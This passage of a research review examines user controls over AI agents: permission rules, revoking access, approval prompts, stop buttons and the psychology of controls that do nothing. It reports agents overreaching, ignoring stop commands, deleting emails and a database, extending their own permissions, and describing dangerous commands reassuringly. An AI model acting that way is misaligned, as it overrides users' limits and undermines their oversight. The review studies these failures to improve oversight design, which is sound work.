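| Never | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| Ask | 199 | 66 | 0.33 |
| Allow | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The simulation's design determines the values for "never" and "allow". The experiment measured how often people chose them, which was rarely. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which postpones the decision. This was understandable for spending, where "never" would also have blocked things the user needed. But every action involving private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user needed there, and 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not have known when they set the rule that all of these actions would be overreach.

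People with their own rules approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent for those asked to approve every action and 46.1 per cent for those with model review. Selection explains part of the gap, because the "never" rules had already blocked some actions that people would have refused. But even if they had been asked about those 31 actions and refused them all, they would still have approved 133 out of 230, or 58 per cent. Yan's design does not show what accounts for the rest of the gap.

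Some of the overreach in this experiment may have been welcome, since a person might be glad of the insurance. But in 56 cases, people were asked to approve an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24. The experiment involved no real money or messages, which may have made people less cautious.

Yan also recruited some late participants only for the group with its own rules, which weakens the random assignment. Among the 94 people recruited before that change, the gap between this group and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

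### Taking a permission back

Users who regret a rule need a way to change it, but researchers have paid little attention to this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 papers and systems from 2024 to 2026 that handle individual users' permissions. They compared how users specify their wishes, how the system turns these into rules, and what enforces the rules.

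Six of the systems let users write permissions in ordinary language, and five others predict what to permit from the context instead of using user-written rules. Eleven express their rules in formal, mathematical terms. Twelve enforce their rules through ordinary code or by asking the user, without relying on a model's judgement. None fully combines low user effort, formal rules and enforcement that does not depend on a model, and none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

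Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users edit or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Another two systems learn from users' choices to allow or deny actions but give users no way to prevent or undo this learning, so clicking Allow once in a hurry could create a lasting rule.

The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 were generally better at this. The clear exception was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where they found no way to withdraw access to a folder within a session. A new session starts without that access, but the old one stays in the history and still has it when the user reopens it. As far as they could tell, users could permanently remove access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the program. Anthropic may have changed this since.

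### Private again, but still readable

Even a revoke button that works may leave access open elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft Copilot kept returning content from GitHub code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Copilot was drawing on cached copies, which services keep to avoid fetching the same material again. The copies came from more than 20,000 repositories and contained keys, tokens and internal software packages. Wang and colleagues took the case from public incident records and did not investigate it themselves, so the mechanism is more certain than the exact number of repositories.

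The control the owners used did change who could read the repository on GitHub, but it didn't affect what another service had already copied. If a service checks permission only when it makes a copy, the copy stays as public as the original was then. To apply a later change in permission, the service has to either check again each time it uses the copy, which slows it down, or discard its copies after a short time.

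Anyone who copied a key or token while a repository was public can keep using it after the owner makes the repository private, because that change does not affect the service that accepts it. The owner has to cancel it at that service and issue a new one. Until then, a token with no expiry date keeps working, so using tokens that expire after an hour limits the damage if the owner forgets.

Permissions also outlast the purpose they were granted for. A team may give an agent a token for one migration and leave it in the settings for the next job. The agent then has access that no current task requires, even though nobody has broken a rule. One risky kind of grant is permission to run a command outside the sandbox. Joshi would make that permission apply only to the exact command approved, so that changing a single character triggers a new request. Joshi would also keep saved grants in a file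 the model cannot write to, since an agent that could edit the file could extend its own permissions. Crewroom passed its tests of both controls.

How long access survives depends on whichever route closes last. If each lifetime runs from the moment the user revokes the permission, then:

**Time until access ends = max(cached copies, tokens, open sessions)**

Suppose cached copies expire after 24 hours and tokens after one hour, but old sessions never expire. Access then never ends, and shortening the tokens to five minutes would not change this, although it would make the system look more secure. A developer first has to find the access route that takes longest to close. A user who sees "access removed" cannot tell which routes the message covers.

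### Constant requests or hidden review

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend either to ask the user very often or to let a model decide with little explanation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for that browser.

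Claude's chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log showed that the system had marked the request as requiring no approval. An unsent draft does little harm, so skipping approval may have been sensible. But "Needs approval" is a partial control, because the label leads people to expect to be asked and no setting made Claude ask every time. Codex was more open about the same trade-off, with a labelled switch for automatic review that was off by default. However, the switch covered every tool in the session, so users could not turn automatic review off for email alone.

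Asking the user for approval helps because the user knows what they want and the model may not, but it takes time. In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action took about eight seconds per decision, and at that pace 200 requests would take 26 minutes. People also tend to check less carefully as the requests pile up. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of requests. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but about 13 in every 14 interruptions did not change what the agent did.

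Approval requests also don't work when nobody is there to answer them. Joshi's rule is that a scheduled overnight job should immediately refuse any action that would need a person's approval, and Crewroom did this. When someone is there, the request should show the harness's warning above the model's description of the action, because the model may describe a dangerous command in reassuring terms.

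The case for automated review is stronger than the results for Yan's participants suggest. The reviewing model referred all seven overreach actions and three required ones to the user, and let the other eight run. A person had approved every overreach action that went through in that group. If the model had refused the ten actions it referred, it would have blocked all the overreach, but also three required actions. However, this was a single set of 18 decisions, and Yan's test of tool labels shows that a model can miss dangerous cases when they are harder to recognise.

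It therefore seems best to keep the few irreversible actions out of both systems, using deny rules and narrow credentials, and to let a model review the rest, with users able to see its decisions and switch it off. None of these studies tested that combination. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. For repetitive actions, Yan suggests that the system propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to one recipient. Confirmation matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warn, repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a system that turned it into a standing permission without asking could record a preference the user never had.

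## Why people believe in controls that do nothing

Some slot machines have a button that stops the reels. The machine fixes the result when the reels start to spin, so the button changes only what the player sees. According to Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, many gamblers who use the button just before a win still feel strongly that they caused it. An agent's Stop button can fail in much the same way, by changing the display while the agent keeps working.

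Psychologists have studied belief in controls that do nothing for more than fifty years, first with lotteries, lights and pills, and more recently with social media settings. The most famous early findings have held up badly. Research on how people judge cause and effect better explains why a button that does nothing can seem to work.

### Lottery tickets

Langer (1975) named the phenomenon in *The Illusion of Control* and defined it as expecting to succeed more often than the true odds justify. In her best-known experiment, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, which were cards picturing football players. 27 workers chose their own card, and 26 took one the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

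In another of her experiments, people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket either over several days or all at once. They could then swap the ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers over several days, 64 per cent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of those who learned them all at once.

People can ask a high price for a ticket without believing it has better odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that someone who picked a favourite player may just like the card, and that people may dread seeing a ticket win after they have given it up. Other researchers had already had trouble repeating Langer's results. In 1995 Kühberger and colleagues ran four experiments to try to repeat them, and "none of them was successful", as quoted in *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015).

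Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, and registered their plans in advance. In the first, people either picked three numbers from one to six or received three at random, then rated their chance of winning on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 5.49 for people who picked and 5.45 for people who didn't. To check that their measures could detect real control, the researchers later gave some people numbers with different odds, from 10 to 60 per cent. People who could choose bet an average of 25 cents of a 50-cent bonus, compared with 20 cents for people who had no choice. When every number had the same odds, both groups bet an average of 18 cents.

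People did give better odds to a box they had chosen when one of three identical boxes held a dollar. They gave it a 35.6 per cent chance, compared with 32.1 per cent among people who had not chosen theirs. But choosing may not have caused the difference. Suppose one person in ten already thinks the middle box is lucky. If these people can choose, they all take it, but if a computer assigns the boxes, only about a third of them get it. The average estimate for "my box" is then higher among choosers, although choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs. When Klusowski and colleagues compared estimates for the box each person favoured, the estimates were no higher among people who had chosen.

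In *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. About 22 per cent gave the boxes unequal odds whether they had chosen a box or been given one, and 21 per cent did so before they had a box. Belief in things like horoscopes and unlucky numbers predicted the error, but choosing a box did not.

Clark and Wohl accept that choosing by itself changes very little. They argue that choice was only one of the factors Langer proposed, along with competition, familiarity and involvement, and that real lottery players choose birthdays because they already think those numbers are special. Their defence supports much of Langer's idea, but not the part that designers of settings might most like to rely on, because a choice between identical options does not seem to convince people that they are in control.

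### Lights, pills and flashes

People can overestimate their control even when they press a button many times and see what happens each time. In a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, students chose whether to press a button in each of a series of trials and saw whether a light came on. Afterwards they estimated how much control they had had. When the button did nothing, students without symptoms of depression tended to overestimate their control if the light came on often or if they wanted it to come on.

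The correct answer in such a task is calculated the same way as the control effect, by subtracting how often the light comes on without a press from how often it comes on after one. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a pill. If 80 of 100 patients who take the pill recover, and so do 80 of 100 who don't, the difference is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. People who see such records one patient at a time often conclude that the pill works. They are more likely to do so if recovery is common or if most of the patients took the pill. In both cases they see more patients who took it and recovered.

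In *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect*, Blanco, Matute and Vadillo (2012) counted how often students pressed a space bar that had no effect. The students watched 50 flashes on a screen and could press the bar after each one to try to bring on the next. They learned beforehand that a flash after one second meant success and a flash after five seconds meant failure. The program ignored the space bar and showed a fixed sequence of 38 quick flashes and 12 slow ones. When asked how much the flashes had depended on what they did, 49 students gave an average answer of 37 on a scale from 0 to 100.

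On average, the students pressed on 75 per cent of the trials. A student who pressed that often would have seen 28 or 29 quick flashes after a press (50 × 0.75 × 0.76) and only 9 or 10 without one. The student would remember many successes after pressing, but would have few trials without a press to show that the button was useless. Students who pressed more often also gave higher ratings. In a second study, the researchers used instructions to change how often people pressed. One group pressed on 48 per cent of trials and gave an average rating of 26, while the other pressed on 65 per cent and gave an average of 31.

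Other tasks have produced higher ratings. In *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, people decided whether to give a useless medicine to a series of fictional patients. Ordinary participants rated their influence on recovery at 57 out of 100, and pathological gamblers rated theirs at 71.

It is easy to read too much into these averages. The scale stops at zero, so people who are unsure can err only upwards, and an average of 37 may include many who only weakly believe that the space bar works. People can also judge their control fairly well. According to the research summarised in *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning*, they generally notice when their actions make a difference, and they rate a useless action close to zero when the outcome is rare.

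Some of the error may be sound reasoning that counts the pauses between trials as well as the trials themselves. *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes experiments by Msetfi and colleagues, who varied the length of the pauses. People without depressive symptoms overestimated their control of the light only when the pauses were long and the light came on often. During a pause nobody can press and the light stays off, so a person who counts the pauses has extra evidence that no press means no light. Suppose the light comes on in 15 of 20 trials with a press and in 15 of 20 without. If the person counts only the trials, the difference between the two rates is zero. If the person also counts 40 pauses, the light came on in 15 of 60 moments without a press, and the difference becomes 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50.

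Alloy and Abramson's other claim, that mildly depressed people judge their control more accurately, is in doubt. Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce it in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*. According to Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser*, Alloy replied that they had recreated only the second of the four original experiments, which had the least robust findings. The dispute matters less than it seems to for a useless button, because the link with mood in Blanco and colleagues' data disappeared once they accounted for how often people pressed.

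### Crossings and lifts

Some everyday controls said to do nothing used to work, or still work in part. Many walk buttons in New York City once worked but no longer do. In Britain, some crossing buttons make a difference only at certain junctions or at night, so a pedestrian who tests one at noon can wrongly conclude that it does nothing at night either. Even the office thermostat, notorious for doing nothing, sometimes shifts the temperature by about a degree, however far someone turns the dial.

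Lifts are a weaker case. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, mention fake door-close buttons as existing placebos but do not estimate how common they are. Clark and Wohl discuss disabled lift buttons in a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine that they are late for a meeting and know that the buttons on their campus are disconnected, and predict that most would hammer on the button anyway. If they are right, pressing a button is poor evidence that someone believes in it, because pressing takes almost no effort and might work.

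### A slider that shuffled the posts

Social media settings are closer to the controls on agents, since both act on software that users cannot see into. In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues used an interview study and an online study to test a slider that was supposed to adjust how popular the posts in a person's feed were. The slider worked for some people and put the posts in random order for others. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a control, whether or not it worked. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with no slider.

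When posts didn't fit the setting, people seldom realized that the slider did nothing. They found reasons why an unexpected post matched the setting after all, or blamed themselves for the mismatch. They did the same with the working slider, so this behavior wasn't specific to the fake one. Such explanations are easy to find because nobody knows exactly which posts a "popular" feed should contain.

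Looking plausible may not be enough for a setting to please its users. In the same research, Vaccaro and colleagues found that using the settings people already had on their own social media made little difference to their satisfaction. People often relied on their own tricks instead, such as scrolling quickly past what they did not want.

### Five versions of a feed

Vaccaro also worked on the 2025 study, which examined why a slider that does nothing would please users. The participants were 762 US adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds on a copy of the site that the researchers had built, then rated how satisfied and in control they felt. Most feeds started in chronological order, and both sliders were off until a participant switched them on.

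| What the person had | People | Used it |
|---|---|---|
| No setting, posts in time order | 66 | |
| No setting, posts in random order | 66 | |
| Working popularity slider | 254 | 80 (32%) |
| Placebo slider, which shuffled the posts | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Button that swapped the first two threads | 150 | 43 (29%) |

The estimated gain from a setting was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Even that overstates the placebo effect, because it compares the two groups that were furthest apart, people with the working slider and people with a random feed and no setting.

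Low use explains part of the shortfall, since a slider is unlikely to fool people who don't touch it. But even if the whole 0.13-point gain came from the 32 per cent who used the working slider, they would have gained an average of about 0.4 points, less than half of what Vaccaro and colleagues found.

Hsu and colleagues designed the five conditions to separate four explanations. For each explanation, they estimated the probability of an effect large enough to matter, which they defined as a rise of at least 10 per cent in the odds of a high rating.

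| Explanation | What it predicts | Probability of an effect that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation: people think the slider will improve the feed | Those who use a slider, even a placebo, feel more in control and are therefore more satisfied | 92% for the placebo's effect on feeling in control, 85% for the working slider's |
| Clicking: people have come to associate clicking with satisfaction | Those who click anything, even the swap button, are more satisfied without feeling more in control | 25% for the swap button, less for the sliders |
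| Having the option: people value a control they could use | Those who leave the slider alone still feel more in control and more satisfied | 9% for the slider's effect on feeling in control |
| Randomness: shuffling brings up fresher posts | A random feed is more satisfying with no setting at all | 11% |

The randomness explanation would have been a problem for the earlier study, because a slider that improves the feed by shuffling it is not a placebo. The data gave this explanation little support. Only the predictions of the expectation explanation were correct. People who used a slider felt somewhat more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied.

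That support is indirect. The researchers did not ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who did may have differed from the rest in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The effect was also small. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8 to 12 per cent, so most people who used it did not feel in control.

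### What could explain the gap

Vaccaro and colleagues recruited Twitter users, whereas nearly everyone in the 2025 experiment browsed a feed built from topics they had picked, such as sport or technology. The slider was always active in the earlier study but had to be switched on in the later one.

Hsu and colleagues therefore ran follow-up experiments that copied more of the original design. The combined data covered 123 people browsing their own Twitter feeds, 27 of whom tried three versions in turn. Some had a slider that was always on and labelled only "Popularity". This time 60 to 67 per cent used the slider they had, about twice the earlier share, yet average satisfaction with the working slider was no higher than without a setting. The largest plausible gain was 0.43 points. So neither low use nor the choice of participants can explain much of the gap, although the sample is too small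 to be certain.

The follow-up also gave some support to the "having the option" account. People with a slider reported feeling more in control even if they had not touched it, but they were not more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people who left the slider alone took "in control" to mean that they could change the feed, while people who used the slider took it to mean that they had changed the feed.

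The researchers could not rule out that the original placebo slider worked partly because it gave people more to read, a useful feature that nobody had advertised. The original study showed ten posts at a time, so people who never moved the slider saw only those ten. Moving it brought up new posts, even when it chose them at random. In the later study, people could keep scrolling for the full minute.

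### Told that an AI was helping

A label can raise people's expectations even when there is no button to press. In *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)*, Kosch and colleagues (2023) gave people word puzzles and told some of them that an AI was adapting the task to support them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally difficult for everyone. Those who believed they had support expected to do better, and they still believed they had done better after solving the puzzles without help.

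People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles. This doesn't show that the belief improved their performance, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

Players felt more immersed in a game when researchers told them that an AI was adapting it, and also when they collected power-ups that had no effect, according to earlier work summarised in *The Illusion of Performance* (2024). Hsu and colleagues describe an "emotion meter" for writing that people judged accurate even though its readings were random. They also report that telling people about an AI raised their ratings even when the description made the AI sound unreliable, perhaps because people already thought well of AI. Attitudes to AI have since soured in many countries, so the same description might raise ratings less today.

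The power-ups have the same weakness as the original slider, because players may have enjoyed collecting shiny objects regardless of what they believed the objects did. The word puzzles are stronger evidence because the description was the only thing to enjoy.

A real change can also give people a sense of control. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control*, had people use versions of the TikTok feed in a laboratory. Their sense of agency rose when they had to start videos themselves by pressing play. Splitting the endless feed into pages had a weaker measured effect, yet participants liked that version best. A satisfaction survey measures how much people like a control, which can differ from how much control it gives them.

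### How far this carries over to agents

None of these experiments gave people an agent to stop or a stored memory to delete, so applying their findings to agents is inference. A lottery player who feels in control is ignoring what everyone knows about lotteries, whereas trusting a new Stop button is sensible because most computer buttons work as labeled. No illusion is needed to explain how that trust starts. The research on cause and effect is more useful for explaining why it survives when the button does nothing.

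It probably survives wherever the promised state is common anyway. That differs a great deal from one control to another.

| Control that does nothing | What could give it away | How often all looks well regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Feed slider | Very little, since no one knows which posts belong | Nearly always |
| Stop button | New commands, messages or changed files | Often, if the agent was about to finish |
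| Delete button for a memory | The assistant repeats the fact | Nearly always, since few chats touch on it |
| "Never delete my photos" | A missing photo | Nearly always, since few tasks involve photos |

The entries in the last column are judgements, not measurements. A failed stop is the easiest failure to notice. The Cursor user whose agent kept committing code after they clicked Stop could see the commits, which were clear evidence that the button had failed. If such failures are frequent, people should learn to distrust the button, just as they rate the effect of a useless action near zero when the outcome is rare. The dangerous case is a button that people press mostly on short jobs, because those jobs soon end anyway and the button can seem to have worked.

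Users of a stop button also resemble the participants who pressed most often in the flashes experiment, because they press whenever they want the agent to stop. Telling people to press less often helped a little in the laboratory, but it would be bad advice for someone whose agent is deleting their files.

Deletion is much harder to judge from experience. Suppose an assistant would bring up a stored door code in one chat out of 50, and the delete button does nothing. The probability that the next 20 chats are all free of the code is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. About two in three users would see nothing wrong and would have reason to trust the button. Hsu and colleagues note that a setting for deleting personal data may never give any feedback, and that we cannot learn how people respond to such a setting from their own sliders, which changed the feed instantly.

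The small effects in the 2025 study suggest that users don't believe everything they see on a screen. The survey by Salerno and colleagues also suggests this, since most practitioners doubted some of the actions their agents reported. People can also distrust controls that work. Hsu and colleagues describe users who thought they were still seeing personalised adverts after turning them off, and suggest that distrust may make even a working setting seem useless. Someone who no longer trusts a working Stop button might cut the power instead, and lose work that the button would have saved.

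Even when a failed deletion has visible effects, the user may not recognise it. If the door code turns up in the twenty-first chat, Alice might think that she mentioned it again last week or deleted the wrong entry. Both guesses are reasonable, and people made similar ones about a slider that was shuffling their posts.

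## What people do when they wrongly believe they are in control

A control that does nothing can leave people worse off than no control, because it can lead them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. They may give an agent more work and watch it less closely if they believe they can stop it, or tell an assistant more if they believe they can delete what it remembers.

Suppose a user without a stop button gives an agent only ten safe jobs a month, each saving $4 worth of time. With a stop button, the user adds five riskier jobs. Each of these also saves $4, but has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong and costing $600, an average loss of $6. The user expects the button to prevent two-thirds of that loss, reducing it to $2. That is less than the $4 saved, so the riskier jobs seem worth handing over.

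| | Ten safe jobs | Five risky jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop button | $40 | Not handed over | $40 |
| Button works as expected | $40 | 5 × ($4 − $2) = $10 | $50 |
| Button does nothing | $40 | 5 × ($4 − $6) = −$10 | $30 |

If a failure cost only $300, the average loss would be $3, and the user would gain $1 per risky job even with the useless button. The harm comes from jobs that are worth handing over with a working control but not without one. If *b* is the benefit of a job, *p* the probability that it goes wrong, *L* the loss if it does, and *e* the share of the loss that the user expects the control to prevent, these are the jobs for which:

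**p × L × (1 − e) < b < p × L**

The range widens as *e* grows, so a false control can do more damage when people expect more protection from it. The calculation doesn't include the possibility that the user also watches the agent less, which could make each failure more harmful.

### Sharing more

Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) tested whether people disclose more when they have more control over publication in *Misplaced Confidences*. In the first experiment, 132 students answered up to 40 questions about themselves for a campus networking site that was supposedly about to launch. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group had less control over whether their answers appeared, but also ran less risk. They answered 61.5 per cent of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8 per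 cent in the first group. Because only half of the second group's profiles would be published, about 31 per cent of the intrusive questions would have had a published answer in that group, compared with 81 per cent in the first.

The students in the lottery held back most on the intrusive questions, and their answers to open-ended questions were no shorter. This suggests that they were not simply making less effort because half of them would have no readers. In a second experiment, with 200 students, those facing a lottery also reported feeling less in control.

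The third experiment, which was closer to a settings screen, asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. The researchers planned to publish the answers anonymously. Some students gave permission just by answering, while others gave it by ticking a box, either one for the whole survey or one for each question. The boxes were empty by default. Everyone with a single box ticked it. When the researchers also asked to publish gender, age and country of birth, which make a person much easier to identify, everyone agreed to that too. The share of answers that students both gave and allowed the researchers to publish was about 25 percentage points higher with a single box than with no box, and about 36 points higher with a box for each question.

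The students had real but partial control over their answers. Leaving a box empty would have kept a student's answers from being published, but no box controlled what readers did with published answers. The experiments suggest that people attend to the part they control and neglect the rest. Someone who tells ChatGPT a secret because they can delete the saved memory, forgetting that the original chat would remain, would be making the same mistake. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there was no objective standard for how much the students should have disclosed, so the experiments don't show that they disclosed too much.

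The paper compares the effect to that of seat belts, which save fewer lives than engineers would predict because people who wear them tend to drive more recklessly. Working seat belts still save lives, but a belt that came undone in every crash would encourage the same recklessness without giving any protection.

### Handing over more

People often refuse to rely on a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that a little control removes much of this reluctance. Participants forecast how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a model off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32 per cent of those who could not change the model's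 forecasts chose to use it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far they could move the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | |
| 2 points | 68% | 1.33 points |
| 5 points | 71% | 2.61 points |
| 10 points | 71% | 5.00 points |

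Some control made a large difference, but five times as much had no detectable further effect. An adjustment of two points is very little when the model is off by 17.5. If people accept a system almost as readily for a trivial control as for a useful one, they might also accept it for a control that does nothing, as long as they believe it works. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, and their participants could see that their adjustments changed the forecasts.

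Some people later gave up their control altogether. In a third experiment, with 818 people, 30 per cent of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round chose to rely on the forecasts alone in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who had to accept them unchanged in the first. Part of that gap may instead have arisen because people who could not adjust the forecasts made none of their own, and so never learned how inaccurate they were at forecasting.

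Relying on the model was a good decision in these experiments. In the last round, people who used only their own forecasts were off by an average of 24.5 points, while people who used only the model's forecasts were off by 18.2. The experiments resemble the case in which a failure costs $300, where handing over more is worthwhile whether or not the button works. An agent with access to the only copy of a family's photos may be closer to the case in which a failure costs $600.

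A sense of control can also make people take more risk with their own money. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), 55 students inflated balloons on a screen. Each pump earned a small sum, which the student lost if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, students averaged 17.0 pumps when they pressed a key for each one and 14.8 when the computer pumped until they stopped it. In a follow-up, students who had less say in how the pumping started felt less in control and took less risk.

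The extra risk was again probably worth taking. The balloons burst at random between the 2nd and 45th pump, and if every point was equally likely, the most profitable plan was to stop after 22 or 23 pumps. Automation made these students more cautious, which suggests that people don't always relax when a machine takes over. A convincing but useless stop button on an AI agent could take that caution away.

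### What the experiments on agents can show

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given people the same agent with and without a stop, undo or approval feature and measured how much work they handed over. The closest is Yan's comparison of three permission systems, which differed in several ways at once. Participants reported feeling about equally in control under all three, but those who wrote their own rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than those who approved every action.

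The agent read the user's private messages, one of the overreaching actions, for 19 of the 35 people who wrote their own rules and 12 of the 34 who had to approve every action. These counts include people whose rules blocked the action, so the gap does not only reflect who received a request. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but Yan's design cannot test that explanation.

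In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) varied the task instead of the control. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was emailing a professor. For that task, they rated their wish for approval at 4.65 out of 5 and their trust at 3.10. They were much more relaxed about finding a file or planning a schedule. If people are cautious mainly about actions that others will see and that they cannot reverse, a false promise of approval or undo could do the most damage there, because it would remove their reason to be cautious.

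*Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agents' actions by how reversible they are, warns that an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The system also needs a copy of the earlier state, the authority to restore it and a verified recovery method. Recovery must not destroy later work, and the system must not promise to undo outside effects that are irreversible. An undo button that perfectly restores an email draft would still fail this standard if its label led the user to expect it to recall the sent email.

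### Watching less

There is weaker evidence that a false sense of control makes people less watchful. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) includes a study of how 12 people used AI day to day. They could describe times when their oversight had slipped, but often had not noticed at the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. If people stop monitoring an agent because its plan looks fine, a stop button is of little use to them.

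People who trust a system do not necessarily give it full control. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) recorded 392 decisions about whether to accept an AI's help. Participants chose to check its work in 230 cases, rejected its help in 114 and delegated fully in 48. Even when their trust was high, they kept control 79.3 per cent of the time. The study measured how much people chose to delegate, which may differ from how closely they watch during a long job. None of these findings comes from comparing people who had a stop button with people who did not, so they cannot show that the button itself reduces attention.

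### Who gets the blame

When a control fails, its users may blame themselves, as some people did when a fake slider shuffled their posts. Other people may blame them too. Commenters told Summer Yue that she should have sent only the word "stop". They were right about how the software worked, but someone whose emails are being deleted can hardly be expected to know which words it recognises.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A "moral crumple zone" is her term for cases where responsibility falls on a person who had little control over what the system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains in its account of her work that a car's crumple zone protects the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. If someone had been watching, with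 a stop button on the screen, when the agent deleted PocketOS's database, an investigator might have asked why they did not press it, even though the deletion took only nine seconds.

Many policies let governments use an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it or controls the final decision. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that if people cannot do that job, the policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithm without solving the problem that prompted them. A company could similarly point to a stop button instead of limiting what its agent can access.

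Neither argument excuses people who could have prevented the harm. Most of the overreach in Yan's experiment happened because a person approved it, and a refusal would have blocked it. The control effect helps to separate cases like these from those where the person could not have prevented the harm. If a button had no effect at the moment of the accident, failing to press it cannot have caused the loss. An investigator therefore needs evidence of what the button could have done at that moment, as well as a record of whether anyone pressed it.

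### When deception helps the user

Some deception may be in the user's interest. According to Hsu and colleagues, Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan used the term "benevolent deception" in 2013 for cases in which users would want a system to deceive them. Hsu and colleagues also cite a survey in which 76 per cent of people accepted a placebo treatment if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21 per cent thought placebos were never acceptable. They consider most placebo settings on social media unethical, but imagine an exception for a user with an eating disorder who asks to see more dieting videos. The user might later approve of the platform having quietly ignored that request.

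Feeling in control also has value. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments were more satisfied when they could adjust the model, and those who accepted it made better forecasts. A false stop button could likewise leave a nervous person better off if it persuaded them to use a safe and helpful agent.

The argument that a control that does nothing is still useful because it comforts people works best when the control hardly matters. A dead button at a pedestrian crossing does little harm, and pressing it may make the wait easier. But a stop button, like a fire extinguisher, exists for the rare occasion when something is going badly wrong, and feeling calmer doesn't help then if it doesn't work.

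A useless stop button also delays better responses, because it gives people a reason to wait that they wouldn't have without a button. If Yue had known that her messages would not stop the agent, she could have gone straight to the computer.

Developers don't need to deceive users to reassure them. If people accept a forecast because they can adjust it by two points, they might also accept an agent with a limited but real control, such as a button that prevents new actions but lets the current command finish. But they may trust this control as much as a stronger one, so its label should state its limit.

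## Privacy and feed settings that outsiders have tested

Researchers have tested the settings on video feeds, websites and phones much more thoroughly than the controls on AI agents. They had no access to the companies' code, so they recorded what the software displayed or sent after someone used a setting. Courts and regulators have had to decide what a company owes users when a setting did less than its label indicated.

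### YouTube's feedback buttons

YouTube's help centre listed "several ways to influence these recommendations", including deleting videos from the watch history (Lodewick, 2022, *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want*). The site also offers "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" and "Dislike" buttons. *Does this button work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested all four controls with 22,722 volunteers.

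The volunteers installed a browser extension, which gave most of them a "Stop Recommending" button on YouTube. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* randomly assigned these people either a button that used one of YouTube's four controls in the background or one that did nothing. This let Mozilla compare the people who pressed each version.

Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos by this rule. The most effective control, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, and "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent.

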